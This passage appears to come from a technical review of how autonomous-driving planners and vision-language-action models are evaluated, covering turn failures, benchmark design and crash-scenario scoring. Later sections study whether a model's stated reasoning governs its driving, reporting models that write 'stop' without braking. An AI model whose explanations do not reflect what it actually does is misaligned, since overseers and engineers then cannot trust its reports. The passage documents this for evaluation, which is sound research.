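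GuardLTF (lite), which is not a VLA, won the nuPlan track. To build it, Shu, Hong and Guo (2026), in *Guarded Latent TransFuser with a Risk-Aware Decision Layer*, started from LTF, a public camera-based planner without a language model, and left its network unchanged. GuardLTF (lite) adds only three rules: a stationary car stays still at first, it may start once the vehicle ahead has moved away, and the car's plan must stay on what the planner detects as road. The table compares it with the original planner and two fuller versions on 1,000 hidden scenes.

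| Entry | Capability score | Mean scene score | Distance per at-fault incident |
|---|---|---|---|
| LTF, unchanged | 2444 | 0.921 | 0.83 km |
| GuardLTF (lite), the winner | 2573 | 0.969 | 1.77 km |
| GuardLTF (+lead) | 2552 | 0.975 | 3.55 km |
| GuardLTF, full system | 2535 | 0.976 | 2.28 km |

The ranking is based on the capability score, which comes from item response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates each scene's difficulty and each entry's ability together. A different version of GuardLTF comes first on each of the three measures. The differences in capability score between these versions mean little, because the 95% intervals are about 300 points wide.

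The distances per incident are also imprecise. On 3,625 public validation scenes, the full system had an incident in 45 scenes and drove 1.86 km per incident, so an average scene covers about 23 metres. If the hidden scenes are similar, 1,000 of them cover about 23 km, and 2.28 and 3.55 km per incident correspond to about ten incidents and six or seven. In 38 of the 45 validation scenes with an incident, the car left the road rather than crashing, and the unchanged planner typically left it by only a few decimetres. The average speed was about 17 km/h (23 metres in 5 seconds), so the nuPlan track seldom tests anything like a truck that appears ahead at 54 km/h.

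On the Physical AI AV track, Lao Siji came third. Gao and colleagues write that it was ahead of most entries built on foundation models, the large pretrained networks on which VLAs are based. But Lao Siji's high scores depend partly on rules that set its speed. On 433 public scenes, it scored 0.908 with these rules and 0.785 without them. KE:SAI's own planner, which contains no language model, scored 0.774 without such rules. One rule, which limits the speed behind a vehicle ahead, accounts for most of Lao Siji's gain. When the team removed it, the number of scenes with an at-fault front collision rose from 15 to 76.

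Hiratsuka and colleagues tested GatedVLA on 150 public scenes, twice each. The basic model scored 0.479. Adding a learned filter that directs the planner to the relevant parts of the image raised the score to 0.517, a difference small enough to be chance. Adding an emergency brake, which uses a separate object detector and fixed rules, raised it to 0.599 and cut the number of scenes with an at-fault collision from 34 to 11. The team chose the brake's thresholds on the same 150 scenes, so the gain may be smaller on other scenes.

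Without the brake, most of GatedVLA's collisions involved slower or stationary vehicles ahead, like the stopped truck in the example. In 64% of the front collisions, the last plan before the crash did not slow the car at all. The model does use its images, since replacing them with black frames increased the error of its planned end points from 1.02 to 1.56 metres, but it did not reliably brake for what they showed.

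Published comparisons outside the competition also favour planners without a language model. KE:SAI's *Learning to Drive in a Day* (2026) introduces a camera-based planner with 68 million parameters, about 150 times fewer than Alpamayo 1.5, and reports that it drives better than Alpamayo 1 and 1.5 in AlpaSim. Its training used about 1,800 hours of public data, compared with 80,000 hours of private data for Alpamayo 1.

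*ARGUS* (Yin, Ramzi and colleagues, 2026) reports a still higher score, 87.3 out of 100 on the Physical AI AV scenes. Its planner first learned to drive in a simulator with simple coloured shapes, where copies of the planner controlled all the road users. It then needed only 25 hours of reconstructed camera views to learn to use realistic images.

Scores from different papers are comparable only if the scenes and rules match. For example, *DriveFoundry* (2026) tests its VLA on 1,607 AlpaSim scenes and follows the protocol used for Alpamayo, which counts close encounters with other road users. Its results are not comparable with scores from the 433 scenes used for Lao Siji.

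### LaWanle: why good planners fail at simple turns

A turn at a junction is a basic manoeuvre, and planners that do well on NAVSIM usually plan it correctly there. In *LaWanle*, Gao and colleagues tested whether these planners can also complete the turn. They collected all 269 suitable turns of about 90 degrees from the three simulators (57 from AlpaSim, 113 from Odyssey and 99 from HUGSIM). On HUGSIM, each agent drove every turn from eight starts that differed slightly in position, heading or speed.

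The test covers the stretch from 20 metres before the junction to 5 metres after it. An agent fails if it causes a collision, leaves the road, does not take the turn, gets stuck or never reaches the junction. Crossing a lane marking or running a red light does not count as a failure, so the test is lenient.

The table shows the share of turns each agent passed. An asterisk marks an agent's "home" simulator, the one on which its developers trained it or reported results.

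| Agent | Kind | AlpaSim | Odyssey | HUGSIM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UniAD | Camera-based | 4% | 9% | 57% |
| AutoVLA | VLA | 19% | 13% | 42% |
| DrivoR | Camera-based | 13% | 38% | 54%* |
| WA-JEPA | Camera-based | 9% | 33% | 68%* |
| Alpamayo 1.5 | VLA | 66%* | 28% | 42% |
| KE:SAI's planner | Camera-based | 54%* | 41% | 51% |
| The team's own, based on openpilot | Camera-based | 76%* | 56% | 47% |
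| Recorded human drive | | 100% | 89% | 88% |

The six released models pass 36% of the turns on average. Four of them also have NAVSIM scores, and in NAVSIM's turning scenes, 86 to 95% of their plans go the right way and break none of the main rules. NAVSIM's criterion is the stricter of the two because it includes red lights.

NAVSIM's turns are easier for two reasons. In about half of those scenes, the human driver has already begun to turn, and nearly every model continues the turn. If the turn has not begun, a plan that goes straight usually stays on the road for the full four seconds and scores almost as well as one that turns. Without the route, KE:SAI's planner lost less than half a point on NAVSIM, but its pass rate on turns in the simulators fell by 7 to 29 percentage points.

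Collisions with other vehicles accounted for about a tenth of the released models' failed turns. More often, the car left the road or hit something beside it.

The overall HUGSIM score also obscures failed turns. WA-JEPA and KE:SAI's planner both score 0.46, although WA-JEPA passes 68% of the turns and KE:SAI's planner passes 51%. Failed turns account for only 8 to 12% of the points lost by the models the team examined, because so many drives end earlier in a collision with scripted traffic.

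### Errors of a few degrees

The eight starts on HUGSIM let the team compare successful and failed attempts at the same turn. Most models had mixed results on 23 to 41% of the turns, passing from some starts and failing from others. The cars' headings diverged inside the junction, and the approach to it did not explain the difference in results. Ten metres before the junction, four out of five cars were within 2 degrees of the heading of the successful ones, and two out of five of these still failed.

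To test whether heading errors cause the failures, Gao and colleagues changed the car's heading at the start of turns that a model normally passed. A 4-degree rotation in one direction made KE:SAI's planner fail 3 of 17 turns, the team's own planner 5 of 27, and WA-JEPA 14 of 44. The same rotation in the other direction caused no failures, and the harmful direction differed between models. Moving the car 5 centimetres sideways caused 1 failure in 176 runs. Sideways shifts are also small in practice. When a model followed a wrong plan for half a second inside a junction, the car turned by 3 to 6 degrees and moved sideways by at most 10 centimetres.

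The opposite experiment gave a clearer result. In turns that had failed, a program measured the difference between the car's heading and the human driver's, then rotated each new plan to correct it. The typical correction was 0.7 degrees on AlpaSim and 1.8 degrees on Odyssey. This rescued 36 of 71 failed turns, while rotations of the same size in a random direction rescued 3. The experiment helps explain the failures, but the correction can't be used on a real car, which has no recorded human path to compare itself with.

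The controller also affects which turns fail. When the team replaced Odyssey's controller with one like AlpaSim's, their own planner passed half as many turns and cut corners instead of running wide. The pass rate on turns therefore measures the planner and the controller together.

Training can improve the pass rate. The original openpilot model, which keeps its lane but has no training for junctions, passed 19% of the AlpaSim turns. Training on human drives raised this to 51%. The team then let the model drive in AlpaSim and trained it to return to the correct path from wherever it ended up, which raised the rate to 76%. The model also improved on simulators it had not trained in, from 11% to 56% on Odyssey and from 3% to 47% on HUGSIM, although 68 of the 100 Odyssey scenes come from drives that also appear in its training data. When the training left out examples from the model's own driving,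 the pass rate was 9 to 15 points lower on each of the three simulators.

### Home advantage

Five of the seven agents have a home simulator, and all five pass the largest share of turns there. Their average is 64% at home and 36% on the other two. (This 36% happens to equal the average of the six released models.)

Most of this advantage comes from AlpaSim. The three agents developed on it pass 65% of its turns on average, and the other four pass 11%. On HUGSIM, the two agents developed on it average 61%, and the others average 48%. UniAD, which was not developed on any of the three simulators, does better on HUGSIM than DrivoR, which was developed on it. HUGSIM's turns come from only 22 places, so the 13-point difference there could easily be chance.

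The AlpaSim gap may exist because Alpamayo 1.5, KE:SAI's planner and the team's own model are adapted to AlpaSim's cameras, roads or way of giving directions, or because their developers picked the versions that scored best in it. Developers can select versions this way without training on the test scenes. For example, DrivoR and WA-JEPA were not trained on HUGSIM's scenes, but their developers could still have used HUGSIM scores to choose between versions. An evaluator should ask which tests the developers used to select a model, as well as what data they trained it on.

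### Choosing a simulator

CARLA is better when the evaluator needs to control the situation. The evaluator can place the truck behind a bend or on a hill, let the agent take any route around it, make other drivers react, and check whether the agent runs red lights. A reconstructed scene is better for testing whether an agent trained on real images can use them to keep control of the car. For the claim about the stopped truck, an evaluator could use CARLA to vary the situation systematically and reconstructed scenes to check that the agent also recognises realistic trucks. If the agent has only seen real images, the evaluator needs a version retrained on CARLA's images for the CARLA tests, and the report should list the two versions as separate agents.

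Agents should be tested on at least one simulator that their developers didn't use to train or select the model. Alpamayo 1.5 passes two-thirds of its turns on AlpaSim but little more than a quarter on Odyssey.

A low score on an unfamiliar simulator may also mean that the agent cannot handle the simulator's cameras or route directions. Results on easy stretches of road help to separate this problem from bad driving. On Odyssey, DrivoR, WA-JEPA, KE:SAI's planner and the team's own planner complete 87 to 91% of straight stretches of the same length as the turns, so their failures are mostly specific to turning. AutoVLA completes only 67% of the straight stretches and UniAD 54%, so an evaluator should check their camera set-up, route format and controller before drawing conclusions about how they handle junctions.

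## Building and scoring dangerous situations

To test whether an agent avoids crashes, an evaluator needs situations in which a crash is likely, and ordinary recordings contain very few. If a human driver comes close to crashing once every 10,000 km, the 120 public hours of nuPlan probably contain no near-crash, because at an average of 20 km/h they cover only about 2,400 km. NAVSIM's filter makes the shortage worse by removing every scene in which the human driver failed the time-to-collision check. Evaluators therefore have to search much larger collections or build dangerous situations themselves.

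### Where the situations come from

One option is to search recordings for rare frames, as the makers of WOD-E2E did in Waymo's driving logs. *Centaur* (2025) describes a similar search of NAVSIM's test scenes. Its researchers sorted the clips by how well a strong planner scored on them and looked for matches with the pre-crash situations defined by NHTSA, the US road safety agency. These range from "lead vehicle stopped" to rare crashes with animals. People then checked the results. (The resulting set, navsafe, is separate from the later benchmark NavSafe-∞.)

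Mined scenes have real images and real road users. But the human driver got through nearly all of them, often by reacting early, so the recording may show a hazard that is already under control. The selection can also be unfair if an evaluator picks the clips on which one planner scored worst, because the set will then be harder for that planner than for its competitors.

Dashcam videos show real crashes, including strange ones that nobody would think of scripting. An evaluator can stop the video a second before the impact and ask a VLM what is about to happen. However, these videos usually come from a single camera and lack exact speeds, LiDAR and a map, which makes a planned path hard to score. If every clip ends in a crash, a model can score well by always predicting one, so the set also needs similar clips in which nothing happens. The evaluator should repeat the questions without the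 images.

Scripted scenarios give more control. CARLA-CTS2, which *HyPlan* (2025) uses for testing, has nine types of scenario in which a pedestrian crosses the road, sometimes from behind a parked car. The types come from GIDAS, a detailed study of road accidents in Germany, and varying their parameters produced about 23,000 scenes. Scenarios can also come from regulations. Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Safety2Drive* that existing datasets lack scenario libraries that comply with regulations. Their benchmark has 70 test items based on standard regulatory tests, so an evaluator can link a failure to a particular requirement.

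Scripted scenarios are repeatable, and each is included for a clear reason. According to *Gen-NCAP*, their disadvantages are the manual work they require and the unrealistic images many simulators produce. Scenarios based on accident statistics also reflect the mistakes of human drivers. Those statistics would not have led anyone to test agents on a wall with a photograph of a road on it, which several agents in Fail2Drive drove into.

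Testers can find an agent's weaknesses faster with adversarial traffic, in which a program chooses another road user and changes its movements to cause a conflict. *SMD* uses a fine-tuned VLM to identify the vehicle most likely to create a hazard from several camera views, and a second model to generate the video. An adversarial driver may behave as no real driver would, or leave the agent no way to avoid a crash. If the program adapts the attack to each agent, the agents' scores are not comparable because they face different tests.

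The remaining method is to edit a real scene. Testers can place the hazard precisely and use the original scene as a comparison. But Dong, Xu and colleagues (2026) write in *OmniSCS* that current methods struggle to keep a scene realistic after editing. An agent might then fail to brake because it does not recognise the hazard, or brake only because the image looks odd.

### NeuroNCAP and NavSafe-∞

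NeuroNCAP, first presented in 2024, was an early attempt to combine scripted dangerous situations with realistic images. Ljungbergh, Tonderski and colleagues (2025) took neural reconstructions of ordinary nuScenes scenes and added a vehicle that was stationary in the car's path, coming towards the car or crossing its path. The scenarios follow the style of Euro NCAP, the European programme that crash-tests new cars for consumers.

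Gao and colleagues report that in closed-loop driving, UniAD and VAD, two camera-based planners with small displacement errors on nuScenes, collided in 89% and 93% of runs. Both planners are now old, and the test covered only three types of conflict, but the result was an early sign that a good open-loop score is weak evidence of how a planner will handle emergencies.

Bao, Ruan and colleagues introduced NavSafe-∞ in 2026, and it covers far more situations. According to *Early Readability of Trajectory Quality in Diffusion Driving Planners* (2026), it has 280 scenarios in 28 categories, each centred on a safety-relevant event and derived from real driving logs. The agent drives through them in a closed loop with realistic images. Not all of the scenarios require an emergency reaction.

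The first two figures in the table come from Gao and colleagues, ReCogDrive's from *Early Readability of Trajectory Quality in Diffusion Driving Planners*, and the rest from *AutoAgent0* (2026).

| Planner | Kind | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Rule-based planner | Fixed rules | 81% |
| Best of 20 learned policies | Learned | 62% |
| DrivoR | Camera-based, no language model | 50.7% |
| SparseDriveV2 | Camera-based, no language model | 48.8% |
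| AutoVLA | VLA | 29.5% |
| ReCogDrive, without reinforcement learning | VLA | 29.4% |
| LTF | Camera-based, no language model | 27.7% |

AutoVLA is less than five points behind DrivoR on NAVSIM, but its success rate in these scenarios is 21 percentage points lower. Gao and colleagues report that better open-loop scores do not reliably lead to better results on NavSafe-∞. With 280 scenarios, the margin of error for a success rate of 62% is about 6 points. Each category has only ten scenarios on average, so results for a single category are very rough.

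The rule-based planner's lead does not mean that fixed rules would be safer in a car. Rule-based planners often receive the exact positions of other road users, as PDM-Closed does. They may also benefit from simple simulated traffic. Karnchanachari and colleagues suspected this in nuPlan, where the best closed-loop planner used much the same car-following rule as the reactive traffic. When *nuPlan-R* replaced that traffic with more realistic drivers, rule-based planners scored lower.

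*AutoAgent0* tries to combine the advantages of both approaches. It keeps an existing planner, checks each of the planner's paths against fixed rules and, if none passes, has a VLM choose a recovery manoeuvre such as braking, reversing or going around. This raised LTF's success rate on NavSafe-∞ from 27.7% to 60.5%, and SparseDriveV2's from 48.8% to 63.6%, but made the ride less comfortable.

The same paper shows why a dangerous scenario needs more than one score. The table gives SparseDriveV2's results on Fail2Drive as the researchers added components one at a time.

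| Version | Success rate | Collisions per route |
|---|---|---|
| Planner alone | 63.4% | 0.445 |
| With rules that reject unsafe paths | 60.0% | 0.095 |
| With better detection of objects as well | 74.0% | 0.050 |
| With recovery manoeuvres as well | 83.4% | 0.145 |

The rules prevented most collisions, but the success rate fell slightly because the car often stopped and did not finish the route. The recovery manoeuvres got it moving again, but collisions nearly tripled. This last version had the highest success rate, so an evaluator using only that measure would choose it over the previous version, which had the fewest collisions.

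### Checking that the crash is avoidable

If no driver could have avoided a crash, it is not evidence against the agent. For a stationary obstacle, a short calculation is usually enough. A car at speed *v* that brakes at a constant rate *b* needs a distance of *v*² / (2*b*) to stop. If the car would reach the obstacle in *τ* seconds at its current speed, the obstacle is *vτ* away, so the time left before the car must start braking is

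*τ* − *v* / (2*b*)

A car travelling at 30 km/h (8.33 metres per second) needs 4.3 metres to stop if it brakes at 8 metres per second squared, about the limit on a dry road. An object 0.5 seconds ahead is 4.2 metres away, so the car would hit it even if it braked at once. An object one second ahead is 8.3 metres away, which leaves 0.48 seconds to react. On a slippery road that limits braking to 4 metres per second squared, the car would need 8.7 metres to stop and would hit that object too.

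The stopped truck is a much easier case. At 15 metres per second and a distance of 40 metres, the agent has about 1.7 seconds for everything from capturing the image to applying the brakes.

The formula leaves out steering, and it is too strict for a pedestrian who may have left the lane before the car arrives. For such cases, the evaluator can run the scenario with a planner that is given exact positions. If the planner gets through, the crash is avoidable. The rule-based planner got through 81% of the 280 NavSafe-∞ scenarios, so at least about 227 are solvable under the benchmark's rules. The other 53 may be impossible or just too hard for that planner. Replaying a recorded human drive can't replace this test, as its low score on HUGSIM shows.

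### ReactBench-AD: the same scene with and without the hazard

Theodoridis, Mohandas and colleagues (2026) built *ReactBench-AD* to test whether an agent ignores a hazard or reacts too weakly, a difference that a collision rate does not show. They inserted a standing pedestrian, a crossing pedestrian or a stationary car into real scenes. The edited image differs from the original only in the pixels of the object and its shadow, so any change in the agent's plan is a response to the object.

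The benchmark uses 3,228 samples from NAVSIM's test scenes and 1,045 from NVIDIA's Physical AI AV dataset, with the car moving at 5 to 40 km/h. Each test works as follows:

1. The program finds where the car's front bumper was 0.5, 1, 1.5 or 2 seconds later in the recording, and places the object there. A crossing pedestrian walks at 1.4 metres per second and reaches that point at the same moment.
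2. It draws the object into the current and earlier frames, in up to four camera views.
3. The model plans a path from the original scene and another from the edited one, with the same random seed.
4. A program scores the first four seconds of both paths in the edited scene, with the object present.

The path from the original scene shows what would happen if the model ignored the object. A path is safe if the car causes no collision and, in the NAVSIM scenes, stays on the road. The Physical AI AV dataset has no map, so only collisions count there. The safety gain is the share of safe paths when the model can see the object, minus the share when it cannot. For example, when a pedestrian stood two seconds ahead in the Physical AI AV scenes, seeing the pedestrian raised Alpamayo 1.5's share of safe paths from 2.3% to 38.0%, a gain of 35.7 points.

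Theodoridis and colleagues tested four VLAs and two world-action models, which build on video-generating networks instead of language models. The table gives the share of safe paths for objects two seconds ahead, with the safety gain in brackets.

| Model | Crossing pedestrian | Standing pedestrian | Stationary car |
|---|---|---|---|
| *NAVSIM scenes* | | | |
| Alpamayo 1.5 (VLA) | 14.6% (+8.7) | 22.7% (+17.6) | 32.5% (+28.8) |
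| Alpamayo 2 (VLA) | 18.9% (+8.4) | 23.5% (+12.3) | 32.6% (+22.4) |
| AutoVLA (VLA) | 1.2% (+0.9) | 1.3% (+1.0) | 3.8% (+3.3) |
| ReCogDrive (VLA) | 0.7% (+0.4) | 0.7% (+0.4) | 2.0% (+1.9) |
| DriveWAM (world-action) | 0.3% (+0.1) | 2.2% (+2.1) | 5.8% (+5.6) |
| SimWAM (world-action) | 0.6% (+0.2) | 1.1% (+0.7) | 2.4% (+2.3) |
| *Physical AI AV scenes* | | | |
| Alpamayo 1.5 (VLA) | 37.8% (+35.1) | 38.0% (+35.7) | 27.4% (+25.7) |
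| Alpamayo 2 (VLA) | 36.2% (+34.1) | 18.1% (+15.9) | 27.2% (+25.2) |

Even in the best case, 62% of the paths were unsafe. AutoVLA and ReCogDrive, which score around 90 on NAVSIM, hardly reacted in scenes from the same dataset. When a pedestrian crossed, more than a third of AutoVLA's paths shifted by less than 5 centimetres on average. The Alpamayo models did better, even though the NAVSIM scenes gave them fewer cameras than usual and frames that were further apart in time. Alpamayo 2 avoided the inserted car in 59% of these scenes but produced a safe path in only 33%, because it often left the road or hit something else.

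Some unsafe paths still show a useful reaction, so Theodoridis and colleagues also measured contact speed, the car's own speed when it hits something. With a standing pedestrian 1.5 seconds ahead in the Physical AI AV scenes, Alpamayo 1.5 lowered its average contact speed from 20.8 to 10.5 km/h, which removes about three quarters of the car's kinetic energy. AutoVLA, ReCogDrive and the world-action models never lowered theirs by as much as 2 km/h. The average includes only scenes in which both of a model's paths cause a collision. Scenes where a model brakes hard enough to avoid the crash drop out, so contact speed needs to be read together with the share of safe paths.

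Unavoidable crashes do not explain the poor results, since leaving them out changes the safety gain by at most 0.2 points. They occur only with objects 0.5 seconds ahead, where they make up 22% of the NAVSIM samples and 28% of the others. The shortest distances are also artificial, because a driver would not normally be doing 25 km/h with a pedestrian standing in plain view less than 4 metres ahead. The results at 1.5 and 2 seconds are therefore more informative about driving.

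Poor image editing is also an unlikely explanation. An ordinary object detector found the inserted object in 99.3% of the front-camera images. Theodoridis and colleagues also tested ReCogDrive and the two world-action models, which use a single frame, on 308 unedited images with a real, nearly stationary vehicle 5 to 15 metres ahead. They changed only the speed and past motion that the models received. With the vehicle 1.5 seconds ahead, at most 1% of the paths were safe, though braking at 3 metres per second squared would have been enough.

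A more serious limitation is that ReactBench-AD is an open-loop test. A model that brakes too gently in one plan might brake harder in the next, so some of the unsafe paths might not end in a crash. On the other hand, the test doesn't count the time the model needs to compute its plan.

### Naming the pedestrian without braking enough

The two Alpamayo models generate a chain of thought before planning, so Theodoridis and colleagues could check whether the models had detected the hazard. When a pedestrian was inserted, the text nearly always changed to an instruction to slow down or stop for them, but the planned path usually didn't slow the car enough to avoid a collision. When a stationary car was inserted, the text was often wrong. It described the car as stationary in only 33% of cases for Alpamayo 1.5 and 24% for Alpamayo 2. For Alpamayo 1.5, the text was most often an instruction to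 keep a distance from the car, as if it were moving.

Theodoridis and colleagues swapped the texts to test how much they mattered. When the models received the original image with the text about the hazard, their paths became only slightly safer. Showing them the object had a larger effect. With the object visible, the right text helped, but not enough. The researchers also replaced the reasoning with an order to stop immediately. This raised Alpamayo 1.5's share of collision-free paths by 7 to 15 percentage points, depending on the object, but it still collided in more than half of the samples. For Alpamayo 2, the share changed by less than 3 points.

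An evaluator who scored only the text would therefore have passed both models on pedestrians. The failure occurs mainly in the step from the language model to the path planner.

Training for a better NAVSIM score may even weaken the reaction. ReCogDrive has a public version from each of its three training stages. Its NAVSIM score (PDMS) rose from 84.1 to 86.5 and then 90.8, while its safety gain for stationary cars, at speeds below 20 km/h, fell from 10.4 to 4.9 and then 3.3 points. SimWAM showed the same pattern over two stages. ReCogDrive's largest drop coincides with a change in how the model outputs its path, so the training goal may not be the only cause. Still, training on data with few emergencies does little to teach a model to brake hard.

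### Teaching a model to brake

Theodoridis and colleagues then tried to fix ReCogDrive. They started from its second-stage version and inserted objects into scenes from NAVSIM's training set. No human had driven the edited scenes, so a program calculated the right response, which was to keep to the recorded path and brake evenly, at no more than 8 metres per second squared, to stop one metre before the object.

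A model could learn from this to brake whenever an image looked edited. To prevent that, the training also included images with the same objects placed outside the car's path, and the original driving as the right answer. A third of the examples contained a hazard, a third contained a harmless object, and a third were unedited. The researchers left the VLM unchanged and trained only the part that plans the path, for 276 small updates.

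| Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Safety gain on the benchmark's NAVSIM scenes | 0.5 points | 41.4 points |
| Safety gain with animals, which the training did not include | 0.1 points | 28.1 points |
| Safe paths with a real stationary vehicle ahead | 6.8% | 54.2% |
| PDMS on ordinary NAVSIM scenes | 86.2 | 86.0 |

The figures are averages over all four distances. The repaired model rarely braked unnecessarily. In the original scenes, it planned a path at least 20% shorter than before in 0.9% of samples.

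The results on real vehicles are the best evidence that the model did not merely learn to recognise edited images. The VLM stayed the same, so it must already have encoded whether the road was blocked, at least in many cases, and the planning part had not learned to use that information. This gives some reason to hope that a language model's general knowledge will help with rare hazards. However, nobody has shown that the repair works in a closed loop or for other models. The result also means that a high score on ReactBench-AD could come from a few hours of training on very similar scenes. An evaluator should ask whether the developers trained on edited hazards and, if they did, test with different objects and a different way of creating the danger.

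Reinforcement learning would probably not have achieved the same result. It strengthens good responses that the model already produces, and in a trial with 32 attempts per scene, only 1.3% of scenes produced an update that would have favoured a safe path.

### Why a failure rate is not a crash rate

Alpamayo 1.5's 62% does not mean it would hit 62% of the pedestrians it meets, because even for a single hazard, the average depends on the mix of distances. For a standing pedestrian in the Physical AI AV scenes, 0.2% of its paths were safe at 0.5 seconds, 5.1% at 1 second, 21.8% at 1.5 seconds and 38.0% at 2 seconds. If all four distances count equally, the average is 16%. If nine out of ten encounters happen at two seconds and the rest are split evenly among the other three distances, it is 35%. Most pedestrians on a real road are visible for longer than two seconds, and ReactBench-AD does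 not cover those encounters.

To estimate how often an agent would crash, the evaluator also needs to know how often each hazard occurs:

crashes per km = sum over all hazards of (encounters per km × probability of a crash per encounter)

Suppose an agent meets a pedestrian standing in its lane once per million kilometres and crashes in 62% of such encounters. It also meets 1,000 stopped vehicles over the same distance and crashes into 1% of them. The first hazard adds 0.62 crashes per million kilometres and the second adds 10. A benchmark that tests both equally often would make the pedestrian look like by far the bigger problem. (It may still deserve priority, because hitting a pedestrian usually does more harm, so a full estimate has to weight crashes by their severity as well.)

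Accident databases such as GIDAS record encounters that ended in a crash, mostly with a human driving, and leave out the far larger number in which somebody braked in time, so they do not provide the missing numbers directly. Driving logs are a better source for common hazards, but even a large fleet may have only a handful of examples of the rarest ones.

The frequencies also depend on the agent. An agent that slows down beside parked cars will rarely have a pedestrian step out one second ahead of it, while one that drives past at full speed will face that situation more often. Tests that begin just before the danger give the cautious agent no credit for slowing down. To measure this caution, an evaluator has to start the scenario while the car is still approaching the parked cars and let the agent choose its speed.

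## Checking whether the agent's words govern its driving, and in time

A language model makes a driving agent slower and larger, so its developers need to show that the language is useful enough to justify the added delay and size. They usually claim that it brings common sense to rare situations, lets passengers give instructions, and explains the agent's decisions.

The best evidence for common sense comes from tests that add reasoning to an otherwise similar model. In *Grounding What Shapes the Plan*, Cho, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested a VLA on 512 high-risk scenes. The basic model's planned paths led to a collision within five seconds in 17.7% of cases. Training it to locate the objects around the car lowered this to 13.6%, and adding reasoning that refers to those objects lowered it to 12.0%.

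The main argument for instructions is convenience, since passengers could tell the car where to go and how to drive without touching any controls (You, Fan and colleagues, *Language2Drive*, 2026).

Explanations would help engineers most after a failure. If an agent hits the stopped truck, its text could show whether it failed to detect the truck or detected it and braked too weakly. But this only works if the text reflects how the agent chose its path. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* (2026) distinguishes functional reasoning, which improves the driving, from faithful reasoning, which reflects the process that produces the action. Most training methods reward only functional reasoning. The paper proposes training a second model, Pinocchio, to rate faithfulness and using its ratings as a reward when training the agent.

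### Changing the text, then the scene

An agent that writes "stop" and plans a stop may still not be acting on its words, because both could come directly from the image. To find out, an evaluator has to change one thing at a time:

1. Plan several times from the same images, motion history and text, with different random seeds. This shows how much the path varies anyway.
2. Delete the text and plan again.
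3. Replace the text with its opposite ("the road is clear, keep going"), and separately with a text of similar length about something irrelevant.
4. Restore the original set-up, remove the truck from the images, and let the agent write a new text and plan a new path.

If the opposite text moves the path in the direction of its meaning, and by more than the path normally varies, the words influence the driving. If the irrelevant text has just as much effect, the agent is probably reacting to unusual input. In the last step, the text and the path should change together. If only the text changes, it is a poor guide to what the car will do.

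*Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals* (2026) uses both kinds of change, altering the text with everything else fixed and removing the object that the reasoning singled out. It also warns that no single measure fully establishes whether the reasoning is faithful. For example, deleting the text can make an agent drive worse simply because the agent never trained without it.

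### Alpamayo 1.5 and the obstacle in its lane

In *Perceives but Doesn't Brake*, Cercola, Luo and colleagues (2026) investigated why Alpamayo 1.5 names hazards without braking enough, a failure also seen on ReactBench-AD. They built pairs of CARLA scenes that were identical except for a stationary obstacle 8 to 30 metres ahead. When the obstacle was present, 58% of the model's planned paths went through it. A simple classifier using the model's internal image features identified almost perfectly whether the obstacle was there, so the information had reached the model.

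To find out what the plan depended on, they changed one input at a time in 120 recorded drives. Removing the car's past motion changed the planned distance along the road about ten times as much as blanking the cameras did. Swapping the reasoning text changed it least. But most of these drives were ordinary, and text written for one ordinary scene may also fit another, so the swap alone is weak evidence that the plan depends little on the text.

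In another experiment, Cercola and colleagues turned a stopped car 8 metres ahead so that it stood across the lane. The share of texts that called for a stop rose from 10% to 99%, but the planned distance increased by only 0.41 metres. This shows that the text can change greatly with almost no change in the plan. It does not isolate the effect of the words, because turning the car also changes the image and may move the car's nearest edge further away.

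The model also failed in closed loop. In 24 AlpaSim scenes, the vehicle ahead stopped and the agent had to brake to avoid it. The agent slowed by about 2 metres per second compared with a run in which the other vehicle drove on, but it still hit the stopped vehicle in 13 of the 24 scenes.

The researchers then tested whether the model could brake at all. Without changing its weights, they added a penalty during path generation for going past a safe stopping point, which they calculated from the obstacle's exact position. Collisions fell from 13 to zero, although the car typically stopped 18 metres short. So the planning part can produce a stop, but the model's own perception and text do not reliably trigger one.

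A real car has no exact positions to work from. When a small added network estimated the position from the model's image features, the share of paths that went through the obstacle at new CARLA sites fell from 65% to 12%. The network failed on AlpaSim's more realistic images, and even after retraining on them it did not reliably distinguish a stopped car from a moving one.

### Linking words to objects

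Imprecise wording is part of the problem. "Slow down for the truck" could describe gentle braking when the truck is 100 metres away or hard braking when it is 40 metres away. Cho and colleagues therefore built GroundAct, a VLA that keeps a list of up to 64 objects with their positions. When GroundAct mentions an important object in its reasoning, it inserts a pointer to that object's entry in the list. The planner then estimates how close its path comes to the objects with pointers and corrects the path if necessary.

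The pointers were tested by removing or replacing them. The table shows how many percentage points higher the collision rate was than with GroundAct's own choice of objects.

| Object given to the planner | High-risk scenes | Unusual scenes |
|---|---|---|
| None | +4.5 | +7.0 |
| A similar object that is not in the way | +3.2 | +7.7 |
| The nearest object | +1.4 | +2.6 |
| The object with the highest predicted risk | +1.3 | +1.5 |

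The pointers clearly affect the plan, whereas Cercola and colleagues did not find a clear effect for Alpamayo's text. But always choosing the nearest object, which requires no language, gives about two thirds of the benefit. Cho and colleagues do not claim that the model's choice is safer than simple rules like this one.

They also propose a measure that any evaluator can use, the transfer gap, which is the collision rate among cases where the agent correctly identified the relevant road user in its reasoning. If an agent correctly describes the truck in 80 scenes and its path hits the truck in 20 of them, the gap is 25%. An agent that always acted properly on a correct description would score close to zero.

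Agreement between text and path is easier to measure, and it can at least reveal bad explanations. Mayumu, Deng and Mukala (2026) examined 300 outputs of Alpamayo-R1, an earlier version of the model. The reasoning matched the scene in 42.5% of them, and its average consistency with the planned path was 48.3%. Cho and colleagues compared the manoeuvres named in the text with the model's own path and with what the human driver did. On a scale where 100 is perfect agreement, Alpamayo 1.5 scored 52 against its own path and 59 against the human's. GroundAct scored 68 and 74. Both models' text matched the human's driving better than the path it was supposed to explain, which is a serious flaw.

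### Following instructions

A car that turns left after a passenger says "turn left" might have turned left anyway. Drive4C, a CARLA benchmark that Sohn and colleagues introduced in 2025, checked in closed loop whether a car carried out an instruction. According to You and colleagues, it did not repeat the same situation with a different instruction, so it could not rule out that the car would have done the same thing regardless.

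Their own benchmark, Language2Drive, does repeat it. Each test is a pair of drives that start from the same situation but have different instructions, such as "turn left" and "go straight", both of them safe and possible. A program with access to the exact state of the simulation completed both drives of every pair, so the tasks are solvable. They fall into four groups:

- single manoeuvres, such as a turn or a lane change
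- behaviour that has to continue for a while, such as staying behind a slow truck
- named places, such as a particular parking space
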